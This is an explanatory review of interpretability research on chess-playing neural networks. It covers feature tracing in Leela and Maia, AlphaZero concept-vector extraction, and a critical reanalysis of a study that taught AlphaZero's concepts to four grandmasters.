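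The names fit simple features well and tactical ones less well. Low recall often means that the name is too broad. A feature called "mate threat by the queen" that is active for only one in ten such threats must respond to some narrower kind, and the researchers don't know which. Other names are more specific than the tests support. The researchers call the feature in the second-to-last row a "checkmate target", but their rule tests only for check. They also picked the 21 features by hand from almost half a million.

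Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, then scored features without knowing which method had produced them. They gave each feature two scores from 1 to 5, one for how consistently it responded to the same thing and one for how complex that thing was.

| Type | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Individual neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

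The features were much easier to understand than individual neurons, but most represented fairly simple things. The players judged the features but weren't trying to learn from them, so the scores don't measure whether anyone's chess improved.

### One move from position to output

Lin and colleagues' most detailed example is a position where White can checkmate immediately by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. The king can't take the queen because a white bishop on d3 protects it, and the black rook on f7 can't take it because a black knight on g7 is in the way. BT4 solves 99.6% of mates in one without search, but it gives this mate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for capturing the knight with a pawn and 26.1% for an exchange of queens.

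The trace begins in the first layer, where features mark the pieces and the squares they control. One feature is active on squares that a black rook protects along its rank, including g7, where the knight stands, but not h7 behind the knight. Attention features in three layers carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. In later layers, other features become active on h7 for a queen attack, for the capture of a pawn with check and for a possible mate. The last layers gather information about each move on its starting and target squares, and the output stage uses only those two squares to calculate how likely the move is.

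The researchers tested several links in this chain by changing the network or the position.

| Change | Probability of the mate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block the three features from carrying information from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Activate the feature for the black rook's protection on h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |

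The evidence for the black rook's part in the trace is convincing. When the researchers marked h7 as protected, three features for an attack on that square dropped to zero and the mate became much less likely, which is how a chess player would react to learning that h7 was protected. The evidence for the bishop is weaker. Blocking the information from d3 lowered the mate's probability by only about five points. Subtracting twice the strength of each of the three features nearly eliminated the mate, but that goes beyond removing them and may push the network into a state that never occurs in play.

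The result for the pawn on g2 is the strangest, because the pawn has nothing to do with the mate. The researchers suggest that because the pawn protects the white queen on h3, the queen doesn't urgently need to move, so the network chooses a safer continuation. Removing the pawn feature did weaken the feature for a queen exchange by 37%. But when they suppressed the exchange feature directly, at double strength, the probability of the mate rose by less than four points, compared with 62 when they removed the pawn feature. Most of the pawn's influence must take some other route, or depend on several routes at once. The trace shows that the pawn feature makes the network less likely to choose the mate, but it doesn't really explain why.

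A player would learn about a quirk of BT4 from this trace, but little about chess. Anyone who can spot a mate in one already knows that a king can't capture a protected queen and that a rook can't capture through a knight on its own side.

### Features in a network that imitates people

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer design that works for both engines and models of human play. The design added more than 100 Elo points to the Leela engine, and versions of Leela with such networks beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Maia-3 uses the same design to predict what a human of a given rating would play, and is right for 57.1% of moves.

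The researchers looked for features in two layers of an earlier version of Maia-3, not in the strong engine. They report that many of the 8,192 features correspond to tactics such as forks and pins. Because the features are in arbitrary order, they described the first ones in each layer as a roughly unbiased sample, which is a fairer test than a hand-picked list. One feature marks an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop, and another marks squares from which the player's knight would give check. Others mark less familiar patterns, such as an empty square next to a rook in the corner. They describe six of the 38 features they list as "not interpretable" and another as "not fully interpretable".

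Some of the unfamiliar patterns may be things that good players do but have no name for, and a coach might find those useful. But Maia-3 learned from human games, so its features are poor evidence of knowledge that no human has. Monroe and colleagues call their interpretability results preliminary, and they didn't test whether players could learn from the features.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters, which is not superhuman either. The rating of the player it imitates is one of its inputs, so he could raise the skill level from 700 to 2500 without changing the network itself. At each level, he removed every attention head in turn and measured how much the score of a given move changed. He then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

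depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

For moves that fork king and queen, this average rose with every increase in rating. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, it moved 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by a pawn, bishop or rook. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two later heads became much more important for knight forks as the rating rose. One of these later heads attends to squares a knight's move apart, often from a valuable piece to a square from which a knight could fork it.

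A deeper layer is not the same as a longer calculation, although Litman notes that human players also plan further ahead as they improve. A fork is a single move, puzzles with mate in one, two and three moves showed similar shifts, and even quiet moves and blunders shifted deeper. A 700-rated player cannot learn from this finding how to see the forks he now misses. Comparing what the later heads respond to at different ratings might help him, but Litman's study did not include any human learners.

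### From a trace to a lesson

A trace shows which parts of a network produced one move in one position. Much of that information, such as the layer where a feature sits, doesn't help with a lesson, which has to teach players what to look for in positions that neither they nor the researchers have examined.

Lin and colleagues' closest example to a lesson is a middlegame position where only a knight sacrifice on e5 keeps White's advantage. They say that even a player rated above 2100 might choose a natural bishop development instead. BT4 gives the sacrifice a probability of 42.7%, more than any other move. From the trace, they conclude that the sacrifice opens a file for a rook, prepares a queen check on f7 and supports the bishop move that the human would have played first. The trace also includes a likely reply by Black.

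A coach could give these reasons, and they come from the network, not from a guess about it. But many bad sacrifices also open a file and prepare a check, so a student can't learn from these reasons why this one is worth a knight.

Part of the difficulty is that a lesson usually compares moves, while the network seems to process each one largely separately. Lin and colleagues listed the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. Of the features on either list, an average of 7% were on both, and less than 2% were when the network was confident. A list of the features that favor the sacrifice therefore contains little about what is wrong with the bishop move.

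None of these six studies tested players before and after showing them a trace. Such a test would be easy to set up, because dictionary methods already produce sets of positions in which the same feature is strongly active, and a coach could use these as exercises. Players don't need exercises for a feature that marks an enemy knight, and the features most likely to teach them something new are the ones the researchers couldn't name. Students would have to work out the ideas behind those features from the positions alone.

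## Extracting concepts that human games lack

Dictionary methods produce thousands of features, and people have to guess which ones contain new ideas. Schut and colleagues narrowed the search from the start. They took positions where AlphaZero's choice of move had changed late in training and looked for directions in its activations that could explain its plans. They kept only the directions that helped teach another network and fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

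### What counts as a concept

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means information that helps with some task, and "unit" means that everything irrelevant has been removed. For example, someone who knows what a beak is can use that concept to recognise birds. In practice, they test whether another agent can learn the concept and then do better at a task. By this definition, a set of chess positions can teach a concept even if nobody can say what the positions have in common.

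They also assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, which they call a concept vector v. For a position with activations z, v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. A linear probe uses the same weighted sum, but here no one has labelled the concept in advance.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of this assumption, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, in which they represent some that way. The strong version is false, since some language models, for example, represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Schut and colleagues need only the weak version, and they accept that they will miss concepts that are not represented as directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise calls linearity a useful approximation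 that holds in some settings.

Whether a concept looks linear can depend on how people define it. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers trained the probes to tell "mine" from "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. AlphaZero's activations also switch between the two players' points of view after every move. Schut and colleagues therefore used every second position to find concepts that concern one player and every position to find those that concern both.

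### Finding a vector from two lines of play

AlphaZero's tree search contains the continuation it prefers and many that it rated lower or visited less. The researchers assume that it prefers one line to another because of some concept, and that this concept is visible in the network's activations at every step. They then solve this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ = Σ|vᵢ|

such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t up to T

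Here zₜ⁺ holds the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ holds those after t moves of the weaker line. The maximum depth T was 5 or 10. Like the penalty on a probe's weights, minimising the L1 norm of v (the sum of its entries' absolute values) sets most entries to zero, which makes the concept minimal. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best answer without trying every combination of activations.

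AlphaZero may also choose between two equally good lines more or less at random. To exclude such cases, the researchers required the lines to differ by at least 0.20 in estimated value or by 10% in visits. They also compared the preferred line with weaker lines that branch off later, which adds inequalities and makes v less likely to mix several concepts.

As printed, the problem has a useless solution in which every entry of v is zero. Both lines then always score zero, so all the inequalities hold, and the norm is as small as possible. A working version must rule this out, for example by requiring the preferred line to score at least 1 higher at each step. The published equations include no such margin, but the following example does.

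Suppose a layer had only three activations and AlphaZero preferred one three-step line to another.

| Step | Preferred line | Weaker line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 4) | (2, 1, 2) | (1, 0, 2) |
| 2 | (4, 1, 3) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 1) |
| 3 | (4, 2, 2) | (3, 1, 3) | (1, 1, −1) |

The third activation shows the largest difference at step 1, but the vector (0, 0, 1) fails because the weaker line scores higher at step 3. The vector (1, 1, 0) works, with leads of 1, 1 and 2, and its norm is 2. The vector (1, 0, 0) also works, with leads of 1, 2 and 1, and its norm is 1. No vector with a smaller norm can work, because no activation differs by more than 1 at step 3. The solver therefore picks the first activation. If that activation measured how much room the pieces have, the concept would be "give the pieces more room", but someone would have to find out separately what the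 activation measures.

Players also choose plans that prevent something, such as a bishop move that stops the opponent from advancing a pawn. For these plans, the researchers reverse the inequality so that the concept is stronger in the weaker line. Replacing v with −v turns one problem into the other without changing the norm, so solving the reversed problem gives the same direction with the opposite sign. A plan that gives the pieces room is therefore mathematically indistinguishable from one that avoids cramping them.

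A vector that satisfies the inequalities is weak evidence of a concept. Layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into its policy and value branches, has 16,384 activations. One starting position supplies perhaps a few dozen inequalities, so some vector will nearly always satisfy them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of their vectors apply only to a single position. Keeping v sparse may encourage this, because each activation belongs to one square, and a vector for a plan that works equally well on either wing needs many more non-zero entries than a vector for a plan in one particular corner.

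Alternatively, v may represent only "good for this player". AlphaZero computes its value estimate from layer 19, and the preferred line usually has the higher estimate, so a vector for value could satisfy the inequalities without representing any particular idea.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) provides some evidence against a simple direction of this kind. Poupart generated better and worse lines of play from Leela's network, without a full tree search, and trained a linear probe to tell them apart. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.54 to 0.58, when guessing would score about 0.5. But the probe used an autoencoder's features, which captured 81% of the variation in the activations, so it may have missed something. Some of those features responded to just one line of play, like entries in a look-up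 table. Poupart also warns that his way of choosing the weaker lines may have influenced the results.

### Checks on concepts people already know

Schut and colleagues checked the optimisation by running it on labelled concepts. For a concept visible in a single position, such as the presence of a queen, they required positions with the concept to score at least as high as positions without it. They measured how often this held for new positions. A random vector would meet the requirement about half the time.

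| Labelled concepts | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces | 99% | 99% |
| Stockfish's handwritten concepts | 76% | 77% |
| Strategic themes | 92% | 90% |
| Openings | 100% | 100% |

The result for pieces mainly shows that the solver works, since the network's input already lists the pieces. The average for Stockfish's concepts covers a wide range of accuracies. Schut and colleagues report perfect accuracy at layer 19 for each side's mobility, but only 40% for the difference between the two sides' threats in the middlegame.

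The strategic themes, such as open files or knight outposts, are the most relevant test because for these the researchers compared lines from the search, as they did when looking for new concepts. The themes come from a puzzle collection with 100 positions per theme. As few as 10 to 25 examples brought accuracy close to its full level. This is encouraging, but a vector for open files might also work for knight outposts if it only marked good lines in general. Testing each vector on the other themes would show whether it was specific to its own theme.

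They also tested whether a vector influences AlphaZero's choice of move, by amplifying it in the activations:

z̃ = (1 − α)·z + α·β·(‖z‖/‖v‖)·v

where α runs from 0 to 1, β sets how much of the vector to add, and ‖·‖ here is ordinary length. The network then finishes its calculation from z̃ instead of z. Amplifying a theme's vector could help the network solve more of that theme's puzzles, and vectors with higher accuracy on new positions helped more.

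The best value of β was 0.01. With that value and α = 0.5, the formula halves the original activations and adds a vector only 1% as long as what remains. Shrinking the activations could change the move by itself. The link between a vector's accuracy and its effect suggests that its direction matters too, but adding random vectors of the same length would test this better.

Amplification also treats the direction that detects a concept as the direction in which the network stores it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that the two can differ. Suppose a network adds (1, 0) to its activations when there is an attack, and (1, 1) when a player has extra space. The vector (1, −1) then detects the attack regardless of space, and (0, 1) detects space regardless of the attack. But adding (1, −1) to the activations raises the reading for attack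 by 2 and lowers the reading for space by 1. The concept vectors are detectors, so amplifying one may also change concepts that it does not detect.

### Positions that AlphaZero learned late

To look for new concepts, the researchers generated 1,308 AlphaZero games from various openings. They compared the final network with an earlier version rated 75 Elo points lower, which by the Elo formula would score about 39% against the final network. They kept the 3,974 positions where the two policies ranked different moves first.

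This filter favours difficult positions, since both versions were already very strong. But a network can switch between two equally good moves without learning anything, as AlphaZero's conflicting preferences in the Ruy Lopez suggest. AlphaZero could also learn something late in training that grandmasters have known for generations.

### Teaching a weaker network

The next filter tests whether a concept helps another network to play more like AlphaZero.

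1. Search 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games for prototypes, meaning positions where the preferred line scores at least as high on v as a weaker line at every step.
2. Divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set.
3. As the student, choose the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version's top move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
4. Train the student to match the final version's policy on the training set.
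5. Measure how often the two agree on the test set.

The measure of agreement is

overlap = (test prototypes where student and teacher prefer the same move) / (all test prototypes)

and training reduces the loss

Σₓ Σₘ πₜ(m|x) · ln(πₜ(m|x) / πₛ(m|x))

where πₜ(m|x) and πₛ(m|x) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to move m in training position x. If the teacher splits its probability 80–20 between two moves and the student splits it 50–50, the position adds 0.19 to the loss. It adds nothing when the two policies match. The student therefore learns from the probabilities of all the moves, including those that AlphaZero rejects.

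For comparison, the researchers trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they show, training on prototypes helped significantly more. After 50 passes through a small set, the student agreed with AlphaZero on the test prototypes as often as a version given 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of ordinary training.

Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. Prototypes may therefore be better training material in general, and some of their advantage may have little to do with the concept. The random split is another weakness, because positions from the same game can end up in both the training and test sets. A student could then benefit from having seen a similar position from a few moves earlier in the game.

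This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors, but teaching didn't necessarily fail for all of them. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the rule for choosing a student, and a vector might have dropped out because no suitable student existed. The filter may also have removed ideas that people could learn, since the researchers trained each student for only five passes when screening vectors.

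The student network in their examples had trained for 16,000 iterations. Kramnik found that AlphaZero still misjudged complicated exchanges at that stage, so an idea that is new to the student may be familiar to any strong player.

Networks can also learn from each other in ways that people can't. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studies language models that pick up a teacher's preferences from seemingly unrelated data. Earlier work suggested that teacher and student must start from the same weights for this to happen, but in the new experiments it also happened when they didn't. AlphaZero's student is an earlier version of its teacher, so the two are unusually closely related. The comparison with random positions partly controls for such learning, because both students learn from the same teacher's probabilities.

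*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a stranger example. The researchers gave the language model Gemma a new word and trained the word's internal representation until it produced one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, its suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median response of another model, Gemini, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models come from Google, which may explain why they share the association, but most people would not guess what the request means. Testing concepts on a student network is a reasonable way to screen them, but tests with people are still needed to show whether people can learn them.

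### Comparing the vectors with human games

To decide where to look for ideas that people lack, Schut and colleagues ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games. For each set, they stacked the activations from one layer into a matrix, with one row per position, and calculated its rank, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe all the rows.

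| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have about 5% more directions than human games at layer 19 and about 3% more at layer 23, in the policy branch. The researchers describe the number of directions, called the rank, as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. They therefore looked for new concepts in those two layers.

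Rank is a poor proxy for the number of concepts. Three concepts can share two dimensions if their directions point 120 degrees apart and only one is active at a time, because each detector then responds only to its own concept. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of features a layer can store and still read linearly may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, as long as few features are active at once. Two sets of games could therefore have the same rank but contain very different numbers of concepts. A higher rank also doesn't mean that AlphaZero's directions include all the human ones.

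The extra directions might simply reflect a greater variety of positions. Schut and colleagues think this unlikely, because AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank at the input. But the input rank mostly reflects which pieces appear on which squares, so it can stay the same while the combinations of pieces, which later layers respond to, become more varied. The result is therefore consistent with either knowledge that humans lack or unusual positions.

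The novelty filter looks at individual vectors. The researchers extract a set of perpendicular directions from each matrix, use the first k of them to rebuild v as closely as possible, and compare the errors:

novelty = ‖v − Σβᵢhᵢ‖² − ‖v − Σγᵢaᵢ‖²

The hᵢ are directions from human games, the aᵢ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and regression finds the β and γ that best fit v. Suppose v is (0.6, 0, 0.8). If human games vary only along the first two axes, the hᵢ can be combined to give the 0.6 but not the 0.8, which leaves a squared error of 0.64. If AlphaZero's games vary along the first and third axes, the aᵢ can be combined to give v exactly, so the novelty of v is 0.64.

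The researchers kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Of every 1,000 original vectors, about 24 passed the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 of those also passed this one.

The comparison favors AlphaZero's games because the researchers found the vectors by contrasting lines that AlphaZero considered in those games. Even a familiar idea might fit these games better than human ones if AlphaZero used it in positions typical of its own play. A useful control would be to extract well-known concepts from the same games and count how many pass as novel.

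The filter also compares v with what grandmasters played, which is only part of what they know. Grandmasters may understand a plan but avoid it because it is risky or takes too much calculation. They may also have considered it during a game and rejected it, or read about it in a book. The 17,184 positions are also a small sample of recorded chess. An idea that passes the filter is therefore uncommon in the sample, as far as a linear method can tell, but it may not belong to M−H, the knowledge that only machines have.

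Schut and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They point out that a complex new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material for activity, but still be new in the situations where it applies. They chose a numerical measure to avoid subjective arguments about what counts as new, but chess experts would still have to settle those arguments before anyone could say that humanity had learned something.

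### Linking new vectors to named concepts

A vector that passes the filters has no name. To get some idea of what it represents, the researchers looked for named concepts that tend to occur in the same positions. They scored every concept on sets of 2,000 positions and predicted each concept's score from all the others:

score of c ≈ Σ βₖ · (score of k)

The researchers drew an arrow from k to c if the coefficient βₖ was statistically significant at the 5% level. The score for a concept found in lines of play combines the values of v·z along AlphaZero's preferred line.

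The researchers started with 1,371 vectors, including those for named concepts, and dropped 580 that had correlations above 0.99 with others. So many near-duplicates suggest that there were far fewer different ideas than vectors. The remaining 791 had 180,609 links, or 29% of all possible ones. That is far more than the 5% expected by chance, but it means the average vector influences about 228 others.

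To check the graph, the researchers taught a student one concept and tested it on five linked concepts and five unlinked ones. They did this for two concepts and adjusted for how easy the test concepts were to learn. The students improved significantly more on the linked concepts, so the links seem to contain some information about which concepts are related.

Links to human concepts are less useful as explanations. One of the concepts the researchers taught to grandmasters is strongly linked to "space" and "recapture". A player who hears this learns roughly what kind of plan to expect, but not when to choose it. The concept also has both a positive and a negative link to space. Schut and colleagues say the positive link arises because the plan gains space, and the negative one because space is easier to gain when a player has little. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers devised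 them after seeing the result.

### Concepts without words

The method produces a vector and a set of positions, with no written description. Schut and colleagues concede that this makes novelty hard to judge. Been Kim, who co-wrote the study, and two colleagues later argued that ordinary language is part of the problem. Their paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), proposes new words for machine concepts, because a familiar name encourages people to assume that the machine's concept is the same as their own. If a researcher calls a vector "space", for instance, he may stop looking for how it differs from what players mean by the word.

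Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may have a longer description in ordinary words, but they think that description would often be too cumbersome to use or combine with other ideas. They also concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. Chess players can use the word "fork" because they have seen many forks and agree on what counts as one. A new word for one of AlphaZero's vectors would need the same kind of shared experience, which a set of prototypes could provide.

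A written description would also make mistakes easier to find. If someone claimed a concept meant "switch wings when the attack has stalled", other players could look for positions where the advice fails. With only a vector and some examples, two people can solve the same puzzles and form different ideas of what connects them. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* starts from a similar contrast between two continuations but uses language models to describe the difference.

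Schut and colleagues instead relied on the grandmasters to find the pattern. They gave the grandmasters positions and AlphaZero's lines, but never told them what the concepts were supposed to be.

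## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a review on the chess site Lichess. Schut and colleagues report the scores without names. They chose players this strong because they suspected that only top experts could learn something beyond existing human chess knowledge. Kramnik, at least, already knew AlphaZero's style well, because he had analysed its play for the earlier study of human concepts in its network.

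### Three phases

Each puzzle was a position, and its solution was AlphaZero's move. For each concept, the researchers randomly assigned four puzzles to the first phase and four to the third.

1. The grandmaster chose a move in 12 or 16 puzzles, which covered three or four concepts.
2. The grandmaster studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuation and a few alternatives.
3. The grandmaster chose a move in new puzzles for the same concepts.

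The players worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. With 12 puzzles, that is ten minutes to solve each one and five to study its solution. They also wrote short summaries of their thinking. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept, so they had to work out the grouping as well as the idea behind each group.

Each player studied different concepts because the researchers couldn't tell in advance which ones people would be able to learn, so they preferred to try many. Since only one person attempted each concept, a low score could reflect either the concept or the player.

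*How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, presents it as an illustration of how interpretability can help people learn from AI. However, the lessons contained best moves and continuations, which players have always got from engines, and nothing from inside the network. The concept vectors only determined which positions the grandmasters saw, so any advantage over ordinary engine study must come from that selection.

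### Scores by player and by concept

All four players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its solutions.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The bottom row and the last column are calculated here from the published counts. The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16. The 44% in the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues also fits 16 puzzles. One of the two totals is presumably a misprint, but the discrepancy makes little difference to the result.

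Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept.

Players who started lower tended to gain more. Luck alone could produce this pattern, because a player who was unlucky in the first phase will usually do better in the next. That effect doesn't explain why the average rose, since the researchers didn't select players for low scores. But the first player accounts for five of the 11 additional solutions. The other three together went from 13 correct out of 40 to 19 out of 39, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.14).

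### How strong the statistical evidence is

Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for the average gain and call the gain statistically significant. A standard error estimates how far an average might be off because individual results vary. None of the following calculations appear in the article, but they need only its counts. If dᵢ is the change in puzzles solved for concept i, d̄ the average change and n the number of concepts, then

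SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Players solve whole puzzles, so each dᵢ is a whole number. The changes must add up to 11, with eight above zero, three at zero and two below. They vary least if five concepts rose by two, three rose by one, three stayed the same and two fell by one. The squares of these changes add up to 25, so the sum in the formula is 25 − 13 × (11/13)² = 15.7. Dividing by 13 × 12 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.32. This is the smallest that fits these counts, so the formula cannot give 0.12.

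The article's main text doesn't give the formula behind the 0.12. One innocent explanation is a mix-up of units. If 0.12 is a share of the four puzzles per concept, it equals 0.48 puzzles, which is consistent with the counts. In a t-test, a standard error of 0.32 would give a p of about 0.02, so the gain would still be fairly unlikely to be chance, while a standard error of 0.48 would give a p of about 0.10.

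Other tests give different answers depending on what they count as one observation.

| One observation is | Result | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | 13 of 52 before, 24 of 51 after | 0.02–0.03 |
| A concept | 8 up, 2 down | 0.11 |
| A player | 4 up, 0 down | 0.13 |

The test on answers overstates the evidence because it treats 103 answers as independent when they come from four people and 13 groups of related puzzles. The other two tests are weak because they ignore the size of each change. With four players, even a perfect result can't give a p-value below 0.125.

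The random division of the puzzles also affected the scores. Suppose a player can solve three of a concept's eight puzzles and learns nothing. Three puzzles can't be split evenly between the two sets, so the player's score for that concept must rise or fall, with equal probability. Three in eight is about the average success rate in this study (37 of 103), so a change of one puzzle for one concept means very little.

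The counts make a real improvement more likely than not but don't establish it. Schut and colleagues say readers should treat the result only as a proof of concept, and that statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

The researchers describe one of the more successful concepts in detail. The player who studied it solved none of its four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the third.

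In one of the first four puzzles, White must choose a ninth move. Black has knights on d4 and f6, and a bishop on g7 behind the f6 knight. The grandmaster played the bishop to e3 (9.Be3), a natural move that develops a piece and influences the centre. AlphaZero plays it to g5 instead. Each row of the continuation below gives White's move and then Black's reply.

| Moves | What happens |
|---|---|
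| 9.Bg5 h6 | The bishop attacks the knight on f6. Black's pawn steps forward from h7 to drive it away. |
| 10.Be3 O-O | The bishop retreats to e3. Black castles, which puts the king on g8. |
| 11.Nxd4 exd4 | White takes the knight on d4, and a black pawn recaptures. |
| 12.Qxd4 Ng4 | White's queen takes that pawn. Black's knight leaves f6, so the bishop on g7 now attacks the queen. |
| 13.hxg4 Bxd4 | White takes the knight and lets Black take the queen. |
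| 14.Bxd4 | White's bishop takes Black's bishop. |

After 10.Be3, the position is the same as after the grandmaster's 9.Be3, with Black to move in both, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. Players usually count a queen as nine points and a bishop or knight as three, so in the queen sacrifice White gives up nine points for six, plus the pawn from move 12. White is better after the sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is vulnerable, but lost if it is on h7. This is probably because White's pawn on g4 can advance and attack the pawn on h6, which helps to open lines towards the king.

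The sacrifice is unusual because White goes on developing pieces with a lasting advantage, without getting an immediate checkmate or winning the material back.

Black can avoid this line, for example by leaving the knight on f6 at move 12. But *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* gives a second reason for the bishop's detour, which makes 9.Bg5 useful even without the queen sacrifice. After 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights on f3, move the other knight to h5 and then push the f-pawn, with a good position. That push is less effective once the h-pawn has moved.

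In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays the quiet queen move 21.Qd2. Five moves later it gives up the b-pawn, although White's king stands behind that pawn on b1. The grandmaster, who had missed 21.Qd2, later pointed out that the queen on d2 also protects a pawn and keeps a black knight out of e4, but called the pawn sacrifice "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the shared concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term or preventive goals, often by improving piece placement. They admit that it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common. This description fits many good moves, so a reader couldn't use it to decide between 9.Bg5 and 9.Be3. If the grandmaster learned something more specific, the published description doesn't include it.

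The players liked the puzzles and called the ideas "clever" and "something new", which suggests the moves were worth showing to strong players. Their praise is weak evidence of learning, because people can admire a solution without being able to solve the next puzzle.

### A concept that one player did not learn

The preprint by Schut and colleagues also describes a concept that one player failed to learn. AlphaZero's move was 33.g4 in one example and 18.a4 in another. Both moves advance a white pawn to the fourth rank, but on opposite sides of the board and at very different stages of the game. A player who had studied 33.g4 would have needed a reason for it that also applied to 18.a4. "Push a pawn" would have been too general, because it applies to almost every position.

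The player may have missed a real connection, or the vector may have grouped positions that share nothing a person could use. The earlier test on a student network doesn't rule out the second possibility. Giving the same puzzles to several other players would help to separate these explanations.

### Other reasons for the improvement

The study has no comparison group. No grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, the control that the researchers had used for the student network. So the study can't show whether the chosen positions taught the players more than the same time spent with AlphaZero in another way, and teaching them more was the main purpose of finding concept vectors.

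A comparison with no lesson would also have been useful. By the third phase, each player had spent three hours on hard puzzles with an unfamiliar kind of solution, so practice alone may have helped.

The players may also have learned to expect odd moves. The filters used to select the puzzles favoured moves that AlphaZero learned late in training and that are missing from human games. After seeing a dozen solutions, a player could reasonably stop choosing the natural move and look for a quiet or strange one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming, but argue that top players are less susceptible to it because they look for non-obvious ideas all the time.

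That reply is only partly convincing. Grandmasters already know that surprising moves exist, but they still have to decide how much time to spend on them. The natural move is usually good enough in a normal game, but it was often wrong in this test, and nobody could know that before the second phase. Someone who chose moves as they would in a normal game might score 0 out of 12, as the first player did. But a player who expects odd moves still has to work out which one to choose, and most positions offer many.

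Priming could also hurt a player's performance if the player rejects a solution because it looks too simple. The researchers mention overthinking as one factor that may have affected the scores.

Another problem is that only AlphaZero's move counted as correct. The preprint includes puzzles where AlphaZero's choice was debatable or was only one of many possible moves. A player could lose a point for a move that was just as good, or gain one by guessing which move AlphaZero would choose. Even when AlphaZero's move is best, a grandmaster may have a good reason to avoid it. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero aims for the best play, while people play against opponents who get tired and run short of time. A queen sacrifice that needs precise play for the next 20 moves may be a poor choice for a human.

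The researchers tested the players only once after the lesson, with puzzles selected in the same way. They measured how often the players chose AlphaZero's move in these positions, not how they did in ordinary games. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a summary on the AI safety forum LessWrong, draws a broader conclusion, that grandmasters "can improve their own play" by observing AlphaZero's.

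### Calculation or concept

The Lichess review offers a different explanation for the wrong answers. The reviewer thinks people often know a concept and notice it in the position, but don't play the move because they overlook something later in the line. Weighing several ideas can also be harder than finding them. If this is right, the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's moves because they calculate less well than it does, and there was no new concept for them to learn.

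The bishop move fits this explanation well. Every grandmaster knows that one can provoke a pawn move before retreating, and Schut and colleagues agree that the general idea isn't new. This line is special because of the queen sacrifice 13.hxg4, four moves later. A player who stops at 12...Ng4, which attacks the queen, will conclude that White can't take the pawn on d4. A player who considers the sacrifice still has to judge a position without a queen and notice that the sacrifice works only with the pawn on h6.

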